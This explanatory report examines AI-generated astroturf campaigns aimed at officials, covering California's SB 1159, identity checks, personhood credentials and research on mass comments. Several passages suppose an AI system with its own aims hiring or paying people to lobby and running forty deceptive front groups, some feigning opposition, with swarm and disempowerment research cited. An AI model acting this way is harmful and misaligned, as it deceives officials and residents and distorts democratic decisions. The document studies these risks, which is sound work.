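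A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 had been sent in people's names without their consent. One of those people, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said the email in his name "was forged."

An assistant spending two minutes on each could have read all 85 emails in under three hours, so the volume was not overwhelming. The emails could still mislead a board member who took them for the spontaneous opinions of 85 constituents. They asked the district to study the economic effects of its rules, which the law already requires it to do. Because they went privately to board members, other groups could not see them and point out that requirement.

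Twenty-two state and local officials then asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and four district attorneys in a letter to investigate both campaigns. According to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, the officials wanted to know who had paid, whose names the campaigns had used without consent and whether anyone had broken the law. It is unclear whether any of the prosecutors opened an investigation. The Sierra Club, which sent the letter, had campaigned for the Southern California rules, so it has an interest in blaming their defeat on fraud. CiviClick also faces complaints in North Carolina, where constituents told local officials they had not sent messages bearing their names.

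### California's SB 1159

California responded with a new law, SB 1159, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed the bill 38 to 0, the Assembly passed it 74 to 0, and the Senate approved the amended version 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) and the legislature's records. The law will probably take effect on 1 January 2027, as most California laws signed in 2026 do.

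Several state laws on public records, meetings, regulations and environmental review let a "person" or "member of the public" request documents or comment on decisions. SB 1159 specifies that AI systems, autonomous agents and robots do not count as either. It also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a human being has contacted a government agency (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159*, 2026).

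The new definition may change little in practice. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the definition's effect is unclear because no government agency was treating AI systems as people.

The ban on false representation is more useful, since it would cover a consultant who invented 20,000 residents and had AI write their letters. It would be harder to apply to a consultant who bought a list of supporters from a contractor and believed everyone on it had agreed. The broadband companies escaped penalties in New York for a similar reason.

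People may still use AI to write to an agency themselves, as long as the "volume and frequency" are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation. A resident who sends one AI-written letter clearly meets that test, and so do 20,000 residents who each send one, even if a single company found them, wrote the letters and paid for everything. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the law as making clear that comments at local meetings must come from real people, but the law does not require anyone to reveal who organized those people.

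Companies also remain "persons" under the public records act and several of the other laws, so under SB 1159, as under Utah's law, an AI system could still act through an ordinary LLC. This is an inference from the text, and no court has considered it.

Agencies may use detection tools to look for AI. SB 1159 refers to the tools that California requires large AI developers to provide, which the committee says check images, audio and video. These could help a clerk who suspects that a speaker on a video call is fake, but they wouldn't work on an emailed letter.

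Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill. They argued that an agency would have to question people to find out whether they had used AI, which could scare off genuine participants. They also argued that an official might dismiss an awkward records request by declaring that an AI had sent it. The second objection is serious for independent groups, which often have to request the same document from dozens of agencies and could save days of work by using software. The committee's amendment protecting people's own use of AI only partly answers this objection, because sending 50 requests in an afternoon may not look like ordinary participation.

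Supporters included the state's associations of cities and counties, which want to save their staff from reading machine-written mail, and the Bay Area air district.

### Whether officials respond to volume

The volume of comments seems to influence federal agencies less than campaign sponsors hope. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Steven Balla and co-authors examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency. They found that the agency seldom changed its rules in the way these campaigns asked and responded less to them than to other comments.

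In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) point out that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Both have had to read and answer public comments in federal jobs. They think a high count gives some idea of a rule's popularity and attracts news coverage, but that only a few of the comments contain information that could improve the rule. They also note that proposals rarely attract as many as 100,000 comments.

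Despite Balla's finding, some of what sponsors send to federal agencies may still work. Bertrand and colleagues found that agencies paid more attention to a company's arguments when a nonprofit it had funded commented on the same rule. If both findings are right, a company may influence an agency more through one credible nonprofit with a good lawyer than through a million postcards.

Elected officials have more reason to count messages, because they want to know how many voters are angry. A letter used to be decent evidence of that anger because it took some effort to write. The air district's board has elected and appointed members, many of whom answer to voters in a city or county. Balla's result therefore applies less to a board like this one than to the Environmental Protection Agency.

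In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether AI-written letters could pass as real ones with state legislators. They had students write letters from the left and the right on each of six subjects, including gun control, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's newest language model at the time, on these letters and had it write more. They sent about 7,200 legislators 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, and counted the replies.

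One journal article reports that legislators' offices answered 17.3 per cent of human-written emails and 15.4 per cent of emails written by GPT-3. If half the emails were of each kind, the roughly 16,000 AI-written emails got about 300 fewer replies than the human-written ones. Brookings reports no real difference in reply rates on gun control, health or education, but on policing, reproductive rights and taxes the rate for AI-written emails was about 4 percentage points lower.

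Some of GPT-3's mistakes were easy to spot. In one letter, "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father. Models have improved a lot since then, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest, and a current model would probably do at least as well.

The experiment measured whether an office thought a letter deserved an answer, though some offices may send everyone the same reply. It didn't measure whether the letter changed anyone's vote. It also involved only four or five emails per legislator, so it doesn't show how an office behaves when 20,000 arrive at once. A legislator who can't recognize one AI-written letter may still find a sudden flood of letters on an obscure subject suspicious, as the air district's staff did.

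### Real people who post AI-written text

A sponsor can have real people publish AI-written text under their own names instead of inventing people. In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) call this "cyborg propaganda". The paper is mainly about social media, but the same method works for letters to officials.

An organizer gives the software an instruction, such as "oppose the new tax bill". The software combines the instruction with data about each supporter and writes a different post for each, imitating how that person normally writes. The supporter opens an app, approves the post and publishes it. The software then tracks which posts do well and adjusts the next batch. One such product, LogiVote, has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

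Every post comes from a real person who agreed to it, so rules against fake accounts don't apply. By the formula above, the genuine share could be 100 per cent. But readers don't know that 5,000 people are posting at once because one organizer asked them to. Kunst and colleagues consider this hidden coordination a bigger problem than the use of AI to write the posts. Old-fashioned postcard campaigns also had an organizer, but readers could tell from the identical wording.

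AI-written messages cost almost nothing to produce, so the main expense is finding people to send them. Some campaigns encourage supporters to report the political views of their friends and neighbors, so that the organizer knows whom to ask next. A sponsor can also pay people to send messages. On the website RentAHuman.ai, people accept tasks that AI systems direct and pay for. An AI system with its own aims could presumably hire people there to write to officials under their real names, although none of the campaigns described here had an AI system as its sponsor.

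The paper also gives the case for these tools. Residents who oppose a company's project may write good posts that nobody sees, because the company can buy advertising and they can't. If they all publish on the same morning, more people may notice. Someone who knows how a bus cut would affect her family but struggles to write formal letters could get help with the wording and still change anything she disagreed with. In a country that arrests dissidents, publishing thousands of messages at once might protect the writers, because the police would struggle to go after all of them.

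People outside organized campaigns are already using AI to write to officials. Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, England, spent hundreds of hours opposing a plan to turn a building near their home into a mosque. They then created Objector, a service that checks planning applications for grounds to object and writes the letters. It gives a few neighbors help similar to what a developer gets from a planning consultant. The service also makes it easier to block homes that other people need, and experts have warned that it could overwhelm planning offices.

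Kunst and colleagues think that the case for small movements holds only under four conditions:

- Poor groups can get the tools on much the same terms as rich ones.
- Participants can see who is giving the instructions, who is paying and why.
- They can substantially change the text before they publish it.
- The public can identify the organizer, who must meet the same disclosure rules as others who spend as much on politics.

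The paper concludes that the commercial products fail all four conditions. Its argument is conceptual and draws partly on companies' own marketing, and it doesn't measure whether these campaigns persuade anyone. Its judgment about access seems too pessimistic for letter-writing, since a small group can now do much of this with an ordinary chatbot and a mailing list. But the condition about changing the text matters a great deal, as Rachel Antell found when software used by Neighbors for Strong Communities reversed her stated opinion.

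AI help benefits small groups most when nobody else is sending officials huge numbers of letters. Of the drivers' club's 200 members, 30 might write to the county board unaided and 150 with AI help. A board that normally gets five letters would notice 150. But if it also received 20,000 fabricated letters, AI help would raise the club's share of the mail only from 0.15 per cent to 0.74 per cent. The club can send only as many genuine letters as it has members willing to sign them, while a sponsor can invent any number of supporters.

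## Loss of trust in genuine groups, and identity checks as a response

The 20,000 fabricated letters can hurt the drivers' club even if they persuade nobody. Once the county board learns they were fake, its members will probably doubt the next batch of letters too, including real ones from the club.

*‘Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns Are Coming* (Schneier on Security, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers sent 1,000 machine-written comments about a Medicaid proposal to a government website. The administrators accepted them as real until the researchers admitted they were fake and asked for their removal. Fake comments also hurt people who sincerely hold the same position. *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort* (Techdirt, 2026) describes a flood of comments against a tax on the rich. A resident who really opposed that tax would find it harder to convince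 a legislator that her neighbors did too.

### What a thousand letters prove

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favors one explanation over another. Here it is the chance that a thousand letters arrive if most residents oppose a rule, divided by the chance that they arrive if most residents don't. A ratio of 1 means the letters are no evidence either way.

Suppose a letter takes an evening to write, so nobody fakes a thousand of them. If most residents oppose the rule, the board has a 60 per cent chance of getting a thousand letters against it. If most don't, the chance is only 2 per cent, because a small minority would have to be unusually energetic to write that many. A thousand letters are therefore 60 / 2 = 30 times as likely if most residents oppose the rule as if most don't.

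A board member initially sees a 20 per cent chance that most residents oppose the rule, or odds of 1 to 4. She multiplies those odds by the ratio of 30 and gets 30 to 4, or 88 per cent, so the letters have rightly changed her mind.

Now suppose letters cost almost nothing, and let *s* be the chance that a sponsor sends a thousand fabricated ones whatever residents think. The board gets a thousand letters if the sponsor acts, or if it doesn't and residents write anyway. The ratio becomes

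(*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.60) / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.02)

| Chance of a sponsored flood (*s*) | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate after a thousand letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30 | 88% |
| 5% | 9.0 | 69% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 21% |

A one-in-twenty chance of a sponsor reduces the ratio by more than two-thirds. When few people oppose the rule, real letters are very unlikely to fill the inbox, so a sponsor is the most likely reason for a full one, even if sponsors are rare.

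Independent groups like the club still have to write letters, even though they get less credit for them. In this model, a thousand letters fail to arrive only if no sponsor acted, so their absence is as strong a sign of public indifference as it was before. It would lower the board member's estimate from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent in every row of the table.

These probabilities are invented, and the model assumes that a sponsor is equally likely to act whichever way residents lean. If sponsors mostly pay for campaigns that are already popular, letters remain better evidence of what residents think. The ratio also applies only to the number of letters as a measure of opinion, not to the arguments in them.

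Easily generated text also weakens individual letters. In *Arguing with the machine*, McCabe observes that a representative could once respect the time a constituent had spent on a rebuttal, even while disagreeing with it. Now anyone with a cheap AI subscription can produce 2,500 polished words.

### Tests of the loss of trust

Loss of trust is easiest to show when the group itself has deceived people. *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017) reports an experiment based on a real case in Switzerland. Before a 2013 referendum on executives' pay, a student job agency advertised for students to open email accounts under false names and attack the proposal in online comments. The agency was working for the public relations firm that ran the campaign against the proposal for a business federation. The federation denied any involvement, and the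 firm's co-owner said the recruiters had acted on their own.

Lock and Seele gave business students at a German university one of two versions of the story, set in an invented country. One version described the astroturfing. In the other, a pro-business student association joined forces with the business federation to argue against the proposal. The researchers invited 220 students and analyzed 82 valid answers, all on seven-point scales:

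| Average rating of the organization | Astroturfing | Student association | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | 2.82 | 3.58 | Yes |
| Authenticity | 3.30 | 3.74 | Narrowly missed (p = .052) |

The gap in trust is large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. But it shows only that students disliked a deception that a researcher had just described to them, and it is reasonable to trust a front group less once it has been exposed. The more worrying result for genuine groups is that the student association also scored below the middle of the scale. Lock and Seele suggest that astroturfing may have made people suspicious of real campaigns, or that people may be skeptical of all lobbying. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The association was also working with a business federation, so it wasn't a clear example of an independent group.

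Students who thought such practices were common trusted the organization less, whichever version they had read. This fits the likelihood ratio, but beliefs about frequency accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in trust. The researchers also didn't assign those beliefs, so students' distrust may have led them to assume that the practices were common.

Sociologists have usually held that people trust advocacy organizations as authentic agents of those they represent. In *Poisoning the Well*, Walker and Le (2022) argue that astroturfing harms this trust in advocacy organizations as a category. If so, exposing a front group in one town could hurt an honest group in another. The harm probably depends on how easily people can tell the two apart, so a tenants' association that has met in the same church hall for 40 years should be at less risk than one founded last month.

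Fakes can also discourage people from speaking. Jensen's *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes online experiments with about 1,300 Americans. In one, researchers copied the federal comment website, invented a gun regulation and showed some participants duplicated comments. People who were already engaged with the subject commented anyway and became more confrontational, but the others, the vast majority, were discouraged. An agency that received duplicated comments would hear less from ordinary people and more from angry ones, even if its staff deleted every fake.

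There is less evidence about the effects of knowing that AI can write the messages. *Generative AI like ChatGPT could help boost democracy* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reported that people who had been warned about mass AI messages expected legislators to pay less attention to email. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes a planned study that would give American adults randomly varied information about such uses of AI, then ask whether emailing a representative seemed effective. Daniel Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* (April 2026) lists a 2025 conference talk on two experiments about AI and political outreach, but no journal article on them. The planned survey covers the public, so it could show whether people give up on writing to officials, but it would not measure whether officials stop reading the messages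 they receive.

### Who can still prove whom they represent

Officials who stop trusting letters still have to hear from someone. The 2021 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website argues that if the comment process were completely discredited, astroturfing firms would be ruined because they would have no public left to imitate. But other lobbyists, who can at least prove who they are, would gain power.

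A 2016 experiment, run before AI-written letters were a concern, gives this argument some support. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked senior congressional staff to imagine that their office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill. The researchers randomly varied who had written the letters, then asked the staff how well they represented constituents' opinions.

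| Supposed writers | Staff who called the letters very or somewhat representative |
| --- | --- |
| Employees of a large local company | 62% |
| Ordinary constituents | 34% |
| Members of a nonprofit citizens' group | 29% |

Each group contained only 17 to 36 staff, so the difference between constituents and the citizens' group could easily be due to chance. The advantage of company employees is less likely to be chance, but it is odd because large companies increasingly organize these letters, much as a citizens' group does. The researchers suggest that staff may think employees know more about issues affecting their firms. A legislator can also easily confirm that a factory exists and employs 3,500 people in her district.

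Similarly, a union with 5,000 dues-paying members can show its accounts to anyone who doubts it. So if Schneier is right, established organizations in general would have an advantage, including some independent ones. New groups, loosely organized groups and people who need to stay anonymous would lose most. Even when a lobbyist proves that a company pays her, she hasn't shown that anyone outside the company agrees with it.

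Officials might also end up knowing less about the public. In the same survey, staff who relied more on mass-membership groups than on business groups judged their constituents' opinions more accurately. This is only a correlation, and staff may have been more accurate because of their groups' politics, since the membership groups were liberal and the business groups mostly conservative. But if membership groups do help staff understand voters, distrust of those groups would make it harder for staff to correct their mistakes about public opinion.

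### Checks on comments and names

An agency could respond by trying to confirm who wrote each comment. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article, distinguishes the three problems in its title. A comment is malattributed if someone submits it under another person's name. Name checks work best against malattribution and do little about a mass campaign in which every participant is real.

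In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, encouraged agencies to use software that groups duplicate comments. It also recommended letting people whose names had been misused ask an agency to remove the comment or their name. Neither step requires commenters to show identification, so the burden on small groups is close to zero. But people can't ask an agency to remove a comment they never find, and duplicate detection fails when AI words every comment differently. Jensen estimates that a person with an ordinary chatbot can now create 10,000 unique comments in a couple of minutes.

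Jensen's suggestions include puzzles that block simple bots, confirmed email addresses, user accounts and monitoring for sudden bursts of traffic. Confirming email addresses would work well against a contractor that copies names from an old marketing list, because most people on the list would ignore or reject the confirmation message. It would have stopped many of the crude fakes in the net neutrality case, but it works poorly against a sponsor that controls 20,000 email addresses.

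Stronger checks would require a home address or a government identity document. Such checks would make it much harder to use invented residents, but they would also exclude real ones. A tenant without current papers might have to spend a day getting them before she could complain about her landlord. A warehouse worker might decide not to report a safety problem if her employer could find her name in a public file. Jensen describes this as a direct trade-off between access and assurance.

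After receiving a suspiciously large number of comments, agencies could contact a random sample of the senders instead of checking everyone. Most commenters would not have to do anything, and the agency could estimate roughly how many names were false. This depends on people replying, though, and only five did when the Southern California air district wrote to a few of the supposed senders of comments it had received.

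Some agencies are instead considering screening out comments that look AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). This is worse than checking names. Jensen warns that detection is extremely difficult and may remove legitimate comments. Even a perfect detector would reject a complaint that an immigrant wrote herself and translated with AI, and it would accept a fabricated letter typed by a human.

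### One credential per person

A personhood credential is meant to show that someone is a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office or a company, checks each applicant and gives each person at most one credential. The holder can then use cryptography to prove to a website that the credential is valid without giving a name. The website also receives a code that stays the same whenever that person returns, so it can reject a second comment from the same person. Every other website receives a different code, so websites can't track someone by comparing these codes.

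A county that required such a credential could stop one person from posing as 20,000. The credential would also protect anonymous commenters better than an identity document does. But it would not reveal who had organized or paid the commenters, and it would not show that they lived in the county unless the issuer checked that too.

A sponsor could also rent other people's credentials. If 19,800 people each accepted $5 to submit a letter, the total would be $99,000, about ten times the cost of the same number of fake letters at the broadband companies' 2017 price. That cost would stop a prankster but not a large company. An AI system acting for itself could presumably rent credentials too if it had the money, since people already accept paid tasks from AI systems on some websites.

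The earlier model shows how a check can both help and hurt. Suppose it cuts the chance of a sponsored flood from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, which raises the likelihood ratio from 1.6 to 9. If the trouble of getting a credential also halves the chance that real residents send a thousand letters, regardless of what most of them think, the ratio reaches only 5.6. The board would still learn more from its mail than it did without the check, but it would hear from fewer residents. Those who dropped out would probably have the least time, the oldest phones or the most reason to fear an iris scan.

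Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also chairs World, a company that gives a credential of this kind to people who let it scan their irises. If a county accepted only World's credential, his company would help decide whose comments on AI data centers the county counted. The county could reduce this problem by accepting credentials from several issuers, but someone with three credentials could then comment three times unless the issuers found a way to compare their lists.

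### Hearings and polls

Officials can also give more weight to people they meet. Douglas Kriner, who ran the experiment with AI-written emails to state legislators, expects legislators to rely less on the volume of written messages and more on town halls and polls (The New Republic, *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*). Susan Lerner of Common Cause New York, which campaigns on government ethics, said politicians might trust email less and focus on face-to-face contact (Gothamist, *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*).

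An in-person hearing keeps out invented people, but a sponsor can still pay real people to attend. A driver who earns $20 an hour would lose $80 in wages by speaking at a four-hour weekday hearing. A company could pay 50 people $80 each to attend, for a total of $4,000, while 50 members of the drivers' club would have to bear the same $4,000 loss themselves. In-person testimony is good evidence that someone cares partly because it costs them money, but that also makes it harder for poor people to testify.

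Participation is already uneven. Neblo (2025) estimated in testimony to Congress that about one in seven American adults contact their member of Congress in a year, after adjusting for people who exaggerate. Those with college degrees are more likely to do so. If officials come to ignore digital messages, people who can't take an afternoon off will lose the easiest way to reach them. Allowing testimony by video would help, but it would bring back some of the doubt about who is speaking.

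Officials may not apply the discount evenly either. *Disagreement driven disengagement?* (Kaylyn Schiff, 2026) surveyed local policymakers and the public, and found some evidence that policymakers are more willing to respond through a channel when they think their supporters use it. An official whose opponents mostly send emails might therefore be quick to attribute a large volume of email to AI.

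Polls avoid some of these problems because the pollster chooses whom to ask. A sponsor can't get into a random sample by sending more messages, and a tenant doesn't have to miss work to answer. With 400 respondents, the margin of error is about five percentage points. But a poll on delivery rules would probably include few delivery drivers or none. It would measure what residents in general think, while the club exists because its members know something most residents don't.

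### When a check becomes a license

Governments that want to control civic life often begin by deciding who may take part in it. Critics of identity checks can fairly ask why a democracy should make this easier. A check introduced to stop fake letters could become a condition for speaking at all, and officials could then use it to control who takes part, much as other governments use registration.

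The US Supreme Court considered a small version of this problem in 2002. The village of Stratton, Ohio, required people to get a permit before going door to door to promote a cause, though it issued permits routinely and free of charge. Jehovah's Witnesses challenged the rule, and the court struck it down, partly because it took away the anonymity of people promoting unpopular causes and prevented them from acting spontaneously. The court found that the village's legitimate interest in preventing fraud did not justify such a broad rule.

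The objection has little force against email confirmation, since no official decides who gets an address. It is much stronger against a single government credential that people need for every comment, petition and political advertisement. Officials could shut a critic out of all three by canceling her credential, without banning her group or taking her to court. Even if they never did, people might stay silent for fear that the government was keeping a record of what they wrote.

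Several limits would keep a check further from a license:

- The issuer has no power to refuse or cancel a credential because of someone's opinions.
- An independent court can quickly restore a credential that someone has lost.
- The agency can't find out the names behind the codes.
- People without a credential can still comment, and the agency still has to read what they write.

An agency needs to know who is writing only if it wants to count opinions, since it can judge an argument or a document on its merits. It could therefore read every comment but count only the verified ones. Federal officials told Jensen that "comments are not votes", so an anonymous engineer with a good objection might lose little at a federal agency under this arrangement. She would lose more before an elected board, which has more reason to count opinions.

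Reading every public comment takes agencies a lot of time. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that officials had to process 700,000 comments on a revised federal limit on fine-particle pollution. Caputo thinks AI could help agencies handle such volumes. In Jensen's gun-regulation experiment, people most trusted a combination of AI and an agency employee, but when the subject was immigration or transgender rights, they preferred employees alone. Using AI might therefore save an agency time but lose it some trust on the subjects that attract the most comments.

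A government could also punish those who invent speakers. The 2021 essay on Schneier's website proposes criminal penalties for firms that deliberately fabricate citizens' voices, and liability for clients that fail to supervise the firms they hire. Client liability would matter more, because it would cover companies like the broadband providers in the net neutrality case. Neither rule would require a tenant or driver to prove anything before writing. But investigators would have to trace a fake letter back to its sponsor, which can take years, and by then the board would have voted.

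## Whether an AI sponsor could dominate a field of advocacy without state authority

A sponsor can fund friendly groups, start new ones, have software do their office work and send officials thousands of letters, all before the same vote. A hypothetical city shows how much influence the sponsor could gain this way.

### Ten independent groups and forty sponsored ones

Suppose an AI company wants to build a data center in a city of 200,000 adults, and the nine-member council must decide whether to give it a tax break. Ten independent groups have opinions about the project. Each has 300 members who live in the city and sends the council 100 letters. The company secretly sets up forty more groups, each of which has ten real members and sends 1,000 letters. Nobody belongs to more than one group.

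If the council gives each side weight in proportion to what it counts, the company's share of influence is its share of the total:

| What the council counts | Independent groups | Company's groups | Company's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organizations | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| Messages | 1,000 | 40,000 | 98% |
| Verified residents | 3,000 | 400 | 12% |
| Separate controllers | 10 | 1 | 9% |

The company does the same things in every row, but its share ranges from 9 to 98 per cent. To use the last row, the council would have to know that one company controls all forty groups.

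Counting residents works only if the council counts each person once. If it added up membership lists instead, it would count 400 people who each joined all forty groups as 16,000. The company could also pay residents to join. At $5 each, it could recruit 2,600 more people for another $13,000 and match the independent groups' 3,000 members, but those 2,600 people would then know that somebody was paying.

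Councils don't follow a strict formula, and a member may skip the letters and ask a neighbor. The company needs to win over only five council members, not the whole city, but those five can ask any of the forty groups who belongs to it and how it pays its bills.

### One AI system behind many groups

If people ran the forty groups, the company would have trouble keeping their stories consistent and their staff quiet. An AI system could help with both.

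In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Schroeder and colleagues argue that one operator could run thousands of such personas. The paper is mostly about social media, but the city's forty groups could work the same way, each with its own spokesperson, history and style.

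The company's groups could also take opposite sides. Suppose eight of the ten independent groups want the council to refuse the tax break and two support it. The company has thirty of its groups support the project and ten pretend to oppose it, asking only for quieter cooling fans and some trees. The council now hears from 18 opponents, ten of which would accept the project with those changes. It might grant them and believe it had found a compromise. Schroeder and colleagues warn of something similar online, where personas in communities that usually disagree could make it look as if both had reached the same opinion.

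An AI system would also need fewer people who might expose it. If each of the forty groups had three employees, 120 people could talk to a reporter. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 per cent. With five employees in total, it would be about 5 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the company might still need many names on paper, since American nonprofit corporations must have human directors. If the same three people directed all forty groups, anyone who compared the filings could notice. Outsiders can also expose a campaign, as Rachel Antell did by testing a website.

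Much of the case that AI swarms cause harm still rests on argument rather than evidence. Schroeder and colleagues call their routes to harm "conditional claims". Their main example from before generative AI is the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that its reliance on human staff limited its speed and ability to adapt. AI could remove those limits, but this doesn't show that a faster operation would persuade people. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still called for tests of how swarms affect people's beliefs, and suggested comparing centrally coordinated accounts, adaptive AI systems and campaigns that mix humans with AI.

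*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) provides some evidence from an experiment that varied the proportion of AI agents in small groups trying to reach agreement. People were less willing to adopt ideas from partners they judged to be AI, but less so when agents made up a large share of the group. They also adopted ideas more readily from partners whose wording was close to the group's average, and a sponsor with forty of the fifty voices would largely determine that average. Still, residents arguing about a data center have more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, and they can ask people they already know.

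### Losing influence without a single sponsor

People might also lose influence without anyone having a plan like that of the city's company. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more importantly because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over most of that work, leaders would have less reason to care what people wanted. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, then use that influence to become richer.

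In the city, then, no single company would need to run all forty groups. Twenty businesses might each set up two AI-run groups for ordinary reasons, such as a zoning dispute or a parking charge. The council would still hear from forty AI-run groups, and exposing one business would leave 38 of them in place.

The paper's evidence is largely historical comparison. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil depend less on their citizens than states funded by taxes, and can more easily ignore them. They also report that labor's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, so when they wrote, that figure did not yet reflect the replacement of workers they fear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

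Current AI systems can already write letters to a council, so that assumption matters mainly for the claim that governments will stop needing people. The nine council members still need residents' votes to keep their seats.

### How many groups a field can hold

Independent groups compete with each other even without a sponsor in the field. In *The Population Ecology of Interest Representation* (1996), the political scientists Virginia Gray and David Lowery borrow a model from biology, in which an environment can support only so many animals of one kind. For interest groups, the limit depends mainly on the number of potential constituents, but new policy issues and close party competition can also raise the limit. As a field fills up, groups compete for the same members, money and access to officials, so fewer new groups form or more old ones close.

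Leaving aside policy issues and party competition, the model says that the number of groups that lobby, *L*, rises with the number that could, *P*, but by less each time:

*L* = *a* + *bP* − *cP*²

If *a* is 0, *b* is 0.35 and *c* is 0.0005, a state with 100 potential lobbying groups has 30 actual ones, and a state with 200 has 50.

Mancur Olson thought that groups in stable societies normally survive indefinitely once they find a way to recruit members, and that they don't limit each other's numbers. If he was right, the company's forty groups wouldn't necessarily force any of the ten to close. On Gray and Lowery's view, some of the ten might close, or a new independent group might never start.

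Lowery, Gray and Monogan explain in *The Construction of Interest Communities* that total counts of groups can't easily settle this. In the example above, the number of groups rises from 30 to 50 while the share of them that lobby falls from 30 to 25 per cent. Gray and Lowery would expect growth to slow because of crowding, while Olson would expect the share to fall because people in larger fields are more tempted to let others do the work.

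Gray and Lowery report in *The expression of density dependence in state communities of organized interests* (2001) that their findings on whether crowding keeps groups out or drives them out changed sharply when they used more complete data. Berkhout, in *Population Ecology of Interest Representation* (2020), still thinks the evidence supports their approach better than Olson's.

None of this research covers groups with an unlimited subsidy, and the model would only partly apply to them. The company's forty groups don't need dues or volunteers, so they could survive in a field too crowded for ordinary groups and would leave most of the city's donors and volunteers to the independent groups. The two sides would compete mainly for officials' time.

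In *Standing in a crowded room* (2020), Hanegraaff, van der Ploeg and Berkhout found that individual organizations had more difficulty reaching policymakers in fields with more groups. Suppose the city's council members have time for 60 meetings before the vote, and every group asks for four. Without the company, the ten independent groups get all 40 meetings they want. If the company adds forty groups, requests rise to 200, and random selection would give the independent groups about 12 meetings and the company about 48. The company would need real people to attend its meetings, or council members willing to meet on a screen.

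Berkhout explains that groups in crowded fields often survive by specializing. One of the ten groups might stop discussing the tax break in general and become the city's expert on the data center's water use. The company could found a water group too, but finding someone who had spent years measuring the river would be harder than founding the group.

### Anyone can start another group

A private sponsor can't stop residents from starting new advocacy groups, so buying silence is expensive. If the sponsor paid every critical group $50,000 a year to drop the subject, it would give people a reason to found more of them.

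The freedom to found new groups is less useful when officials count organizations, because the company has it too. Suppose residents founded 30 more groups, bringing the independent total to 40 and reducing the company's share to half. The company could restore its 80 per cent share by adding 120 groups. With AI tools, this might cost it little more than filing fees, while the residents would have to find people to run their 30. If the council counted residents instead, the company's 120 groups would not help it unless real people joined them.

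A new group also needs to be heard, and the right to found one doesn't guarantee it a meeting, a mailing list or a reporter who returns its calls. Someone who sees fifty groups already working on the data center may reasonably assume that one of them represents her, especially if ten falsely claim to. A crowded field may therefore threaten free entry by keeping people who would have started a group from realizing they need one.

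### Persuading the residents

The company might also try to change residents' minds, so that real people wrote to the council on its behalf. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, doubt that AI makes this much easier. They argue that AI affected the 2024 elections less than many people predicted because mass persuasion is hard with any tool. Voters are hard to reach and already have loyalties. The paper cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections.

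Later experiments suggest that Simon and Altay were right about reach, but that AI can be very persuasive once people engage with it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people discuss British policies in writing with either an AI or a human. The AI moved their opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite debaters and about 7 for professional canvassers. In another test, the AI persuaded people to give Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, compared with 7 pence more for canvassers who had worked as charity fundraisers.

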